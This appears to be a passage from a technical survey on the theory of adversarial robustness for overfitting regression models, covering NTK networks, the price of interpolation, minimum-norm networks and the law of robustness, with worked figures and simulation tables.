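An l2 attack on a linear model exploits the length of θ̂, which is the same at every input. A neural network is more sensitive at some inputs than at others, so proving a similar result requires either a setting in which the network is nearly linear or a different argument. Researchers have produced both kinds of proof, which rely on different mechanisms to explain the vulnerability.

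### Wide networks near their starting weights

Hao and Zhang study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = (1/√(md)) · (sum of uⱼ·max(0, vⱼ·x) over the neurons),

and train all its weights by gradient descent from standard Gaussian starting values. If m is very large, training moves each weight so little that a first-order Taylor expansion in the weights describes the network well. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The expanded network is linear in its m(d + 1) weights, though not in the input. As in linear regression, gradient descent takes it to the interpolator nearest to the starting weights.

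Write l for the trace of the input covariance, which is the average squared length of an input. The true function is assumed to be an expanded network too, with weights at most a distance B from the starting weights. With high probability and up to constant factors, Theorem 3 of Hao and Zhang then gives

standard risk ≤ B²·√(l/d)/n^(1/4) + σ²·(n^(−1/8) + k*/n + n·(sum of λᵢ² over the tail)/l²)

adversarial risk ≥ α²σ²·nT/l².

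The first bound tends to zero and the second to infinity if σ², λ₁ and B stay constant and

- k*/n, n·(sum of λᵢ² over the tail)/l² and l²/(nT) all tend to zero;
- d is much smaller than √m but much larger than both n and l;
- n is much smaller than l^(4/3).

With constant noise, the requirement on l²/(nT) is just the condition that the lower bound diverges. Because T is at most l, the conditions require l to grow more slowly than n but faster than n^(3/4), so the lower bound grows more slowly than n^(1/4).

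In Hao and Zhang's example, d = n², one direction has variance 1, and the others have variances of order n^(−6/5). The lower bound on the adversarial risk grows like n^(1/5), so 100,000 times as much data raises it tenfold, while the upper bound on the standard risk falls only about fourfold. The network's width m must be much larger than n⁴, which is a trillion neurons when n = 1,000.

### The network is nearly linear after all

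A rough calculation, which is new here, shows where nT/l² comes from. The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their derivative vectors, the derivatives of f with respect to all the weights. In high dimension, two different inputs are nearly orthogonal, and for this network their kernel is approximately

(1/d)·(l/(2π) + x·x′/2).

This is the kernel of a linear model with an intercept. For an input paired with itself, the linear formula gives about 0.66·l/d, but the true value is l/d. The difference of 0.34·l/d appears only on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where it acts like a ridge penalty with nλ ≈ 0.68·l. The ridge formula for the noise part then gives a squared length of

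σ²nT/(T + 0.68·l)²,

which is within a constant factor of σ²nT/l² because T ≤ l. So the network stores noise in the low-variance input directions, as ridge regression does, and the attack exploits it in the same way.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* objects that the assumptions on the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model. Those assumptions also make the true function vanishingly small. The derivative vector of f has a squared length of about l/d, so the true function differs from the untrained network by at most about B√(l/d). The untrained network's own outputs have a mean square of about l/(2d). Both quantities vanish because l is much smaller than d, so predicting zero for every input also has vanishing standard risk. The theorem shows that such a network can fit noise with little increase in risk on clean inputs and a large increase under attack,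 but not that it learns anything useful at the same time.

### The price of fitting every label

Peng and Yang assume neither a network nor a linear target. The inputs are spread over the unit cube in a fixed number of dimensions d, and the true function is β times differentiable in the Hölder sense (β = 1 means roughly that its slope is bounded). They consider every estimator that misses no training label by more than a tolerance κ, and ask how small its worst-case adversarial risk over all such functions can be. Up to constant factors, the answer is

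α^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + price of interpolation.

The first term reflects how much the true function can vary within the attack radius, and the second is the usual estimation error. No estimator can avoid either term, whether or not it interpolates. The added risk from interpolation is the average, over inputs and training sets, of the largest (|εᵢ| − κ)² among training points that lie within distance α of the input and have |εᵢ| > κ.

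The short proof of the lower bound takes the true function to be zero. The interpolator must then return the noise εᵢ to within κ at each training point, so the adversary moves the input to the noisiest training point within reach. The argument depends only on how closely the estimator fits the training data. Peng and Yang show that the bound is attainable by taking a good smooth estimator and changing it only in tiny neighborhoods of the training points. Clean inputs almost never land there, so the change adds little error when there is no attack.

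The price depends on both the tolerance and the number of training points within reach, which is of order nα^d.

| Tolerance κ | Attack radius α | Price of interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| At least a constant times √(log n) | Any | No larger than the other two terms |
| Between a constant and (log n)^t, with t < 1/2 | At least of order n^(−1/d) | Falls more slowly than any power of n, if at all |
| At most a constant times σ | Much smaller than n^(−1/d) | nα^d |
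| At most a constant times σ | Of order n^(−1/d) | At least a constant |
| At most a constant times σ | nα^d above a constant times log n | log(nα^d) |

The largest of n Gaussian noise terms is only about σ√(2 log n), so a tolerance of that size barely constrains the fit. This weakens Peng and Yang's description of the first row as showing that mild interpolation is harmless.

Exact interpolators become vulnerable at very small perturbation radii. Ignoring constants, with d = 1, β = 1 and n = 1,000, a good estimator that does not interpolate keeps its usual rate of convergence up to a radius of about 0.1. An interpolator loses that rate at about 0.00001, and its risk no longer converges beyond about 0.001.

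As an example of the curse of sample size, suppose that about seven of 1,000 training points lie within a given radius of a typical input. With a million training points, about 7,000 would lie within the same radius, and the logarithm in the last row would rise from 1.9 to 8.8.

More dimensions improve robustness because training points lie further apart. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n^(−1/d) is 0.99. If such images filled the cube evenly, an l-infinity attack would have to change pixels by a large part of their range to reach another training image. This mechanism can therefore explain the effect of tiny attacks on images only if the images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. The linear mechanism does not require this, since it works best when d is much larger than n.

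As a corollary, Peng and Yang conclude that a neural network cannot be optimally robust, whatever its architecture, if its mean squared training error is below a constant times σ²/n. This holds for the worst case over smooth functions, and only when the labels are noisy.

### Simulations and fuel consumption data

Peng and Yang test the theory with one input variable, drawn uniformly from [−2, 2], and Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. The next table gives their median losses over 100 runs for the true function x³ − x and n = 80.

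| Estimator | No attack | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, altered to fit within 0.75√(log log n) | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| The same, altered to fit within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel (exact fit) | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor (exact fit) | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer ReLU network (exact fit) | 0.823 | 2.639 |

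The first three estimators are identical except at the training points, so the difference between them under attack is due to interpolation alone. The singular-kernel estimator is the clearest case of harmless overfitting turning harmful, since it is nearly as accurate as the best method on clean inputs but five times worse under attack. The neural network is a weaker example because it predicts badly even without an attack.

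More data can also do harm here. For the true function x + cos(3x) and α = 0.1, raising n from 80 to 300 lowers the loss of the ordinary local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121 but raises the loss of the singular-kernel version from 1.233 to 2.246.

The real-data example predicts the fuel consumption of 392 cars. Peng and Yang train a network with three hidden layers on 300 of the cars and repeat this for 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, scaled to [0, 1], the median clean error rises from 0.595 after 30 epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.681 after 1,000. Under an l-infinity attack of radius 0.1, it rises from 1.31 to 3.04, though the last figure has a standard error of 1.2. The error under attack is lowest after 20 epochs, and the clean error is lowest after 30. With seven inputs, the attack does less extra damage late in training. That agrees with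 the theory, but the additional inputs also carry more information about fuel consumption. The experiment also doesn't isolate the role of noise, because longer training changes other things about a network besides how closely it fits noisy labels.

### Minimum-norm networks and training time

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* obtains the same logarithm for the interpolator that an infinitely wide ReLU network with several hidden layers reaches when gradient descent runs forever. Such a network corresponds to a fixed kernel, and its interpolator is the one with the smallest norm in a Sobolev space. This norm measures the size of a function together with its derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2. If the noise is Gaussian, the true function is bounded and nα^d goes to infinity, the adversarial risk is at least log(nα^d) times a constant that depends on d, which stays fixed as n grows.

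The theorem also holds for finite training times above n^(1 + 6/d). The proof bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is comparable to the smallest distance between two training inputs. Among n random points, that distance is about n^(−2/d). Gradient descent needs a time of about n divided by the smallest eigenvalue to fit all the training data, so by this estimate roughly n^(1 + 2/d) would already be enough.

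Stopping much earlier attains the best possible rate. For a true function with s derivatives in the Sobolev sense, where s > d/2, the time to stop is n^((d + 1)/(2s + d)), and the adversarial risk is then of order α^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)). With d = 1, s = 1 and n = 100, this time is about 22, while the divergence theorem applies only after 10¹⁴. Neither theorem covers the times in between.

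In a fixed number of dimensions, the minimum-norm interpolator can also fail on clean inputs, so its divergence under attack is not yet a case of benign overfitting. To get one, the paper borrows a modified kernel from earlier work,

K(x, x′) + n^(−1/5)·exp(−‖x − x′‖/n^(−3/d)),

where K is the network's own kernel. The second term adds a narrow spike at each training point. The spikes absorb the noise, and the interpolator's standard risk tends to zero for any fixed true function that is smooth and vanishes near the edge of the cube. Each spike has a width of about n^(−3/d), so all n of them fill only about n^(−2) of the cube. An adversary can still move inputs into them, and the adversarial risk again grows at least like log(nα^d). The spikes play the same part as the low-variance directions in linear regression, a place to put noise that clean inputs seldom encounter.

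In the paper's experiments, the error first falls and then rises with training time on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a diabetes data set with ten inputs. The paper presents the rise as support for its lower bound. That is doubtful in five dimensions, because at the largest radius tested, 0.05, nα^d exceeds 1 only above about three million examples, and the listed sample sizes run from 50 to 400. The error also rises without any attack, so ordinary overfitting may explain much of the curve. The paper also tests a defense that averages predictions over randomly perturbed copies of the input after trimming the extremes. It keeps the risk stable in one dimension but performs poorly on the other two data sets.

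### The law of robustness

A different line of work seems to point the other way, because it finds that robustness requires more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider any class of functions with p parameters of at most polynomial size. Suppose that the labels lie in [−1, 1], the noise has variance σ², and a function f from the class has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − g. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

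Lipschitz constant of f ≥ (g/σ)·√(nd/p).

The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in f per unit of Euclidean distance. The inputs typically have length about 1 and must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per feature meet both conditions.

The proof starts with a single function f, fixed independently of the data. Since f is nearly constant on most inputs, it matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. Fitting the noise with a bounded Lipschitz constant therefore takes about nd parameters, d times as many as fitting it without that bound.

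Bubeck and Sellke show that nd parameters can also be enough, by placing a smooth bump of radius 1 and height yᵢ at each training point on the unit sphere. In high dimension, a new input lies about √2 away from every training point, so this function predicts zero almost everywhere and is not useful for prediction, even though it interpolates the data smoothly. They also point out that the law does not apply to a model if training stops once its error reaches the noise level.

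### The linear case

A linear model has p = d parameters, and its Lipschitz constant is the l2 norm of its weights. An exact fit has g = σ². The dimension cancels, and the law gives

‖w‖₂ ≥ σ√n,

again up to constants and logarithms. Adding a feature adds one parameter but also one input dimension, so a linear model always falls short of nd parameters by a factor of n.

A direct argument confirms this without the logarithms. If w fits the labels, then X(w − θ) = ε. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per feature, X stretches no vector by more than about 1 + √(n/d), so

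‖w − θ‖₂ ≥ σ√n/(1 + √(n/d)).

When d is much larger than n, the noise part of the minimum-norm interpolator has length σ√n in these units, which is close to the law's lower bound. The law is therefore compatible with Hao and Zhang's linear theorem. Ribeiro and Schön found that the norm shrinks, but for inputs that grow longer with d.

However, the match is exact only when the variances are equal. For general Gaussian inputs, isoperimetry depends on the largest variance λ₁, and the law's bound becomes σ√(n/(dλ₁)). In the worked example with n = 1,000, one strong direction and a million weak ones, the bound is about 0.03, while the minimum-norm interpolator has length 10. The law is consistent with the explosion of adversarial risk under benign overfitting, but it is far too weak to predict it.

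### More parameters than the law requires

Wide networks are a better test of whether extra parameters help. Hao and Zhang's network has m(d + 1) parameters, far more than nd, with m much larger than d². Yet when the inputs in their example are rescaled to unit length, the network's response to an attack is still of order σ√n, as in a linear model. The law permits a smooth interpolator at this size, but gradient descent does not find one in this example.

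The choice of network seems to matter. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) reports results by Bombari and colleagues on two kinds of model. Random-features models, which train only the last layer, remain non-robust at every size by their measure of sensitivity. NTK models with an even activation function become robust once p reaches about nd. An even activation gives the same output for z and −z, which removes the term x·x′ from the kernel. That term made the network behave like a linear model in the calculation above, so its absence may explain the difference.

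Parts of the law hold beyond the setting of the original theorem. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured a bound of √(n/k) for networks with k neurons and weights of any size. This matches the law's rate, since such a network has about kd parameters. According to Peter, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for all continuous piecewise-linear activations, including ReLU.

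*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption on the inputs. For inputs in a bounded region, it gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order g·n^(1/d), whatever the number of parameters. In the case of an exact fit, neighboring training points are only about n^(−1/d) apart and their labels differ by about σ, so any function that fits both must be steep between them. When the dimension d is fixed, overparameterization therefore cannot keep an interpolator of noisy labels smooth as n grows. The distance n^(−1/d) is also the attack radius at which Peng and Yang's interpolators stop converging.
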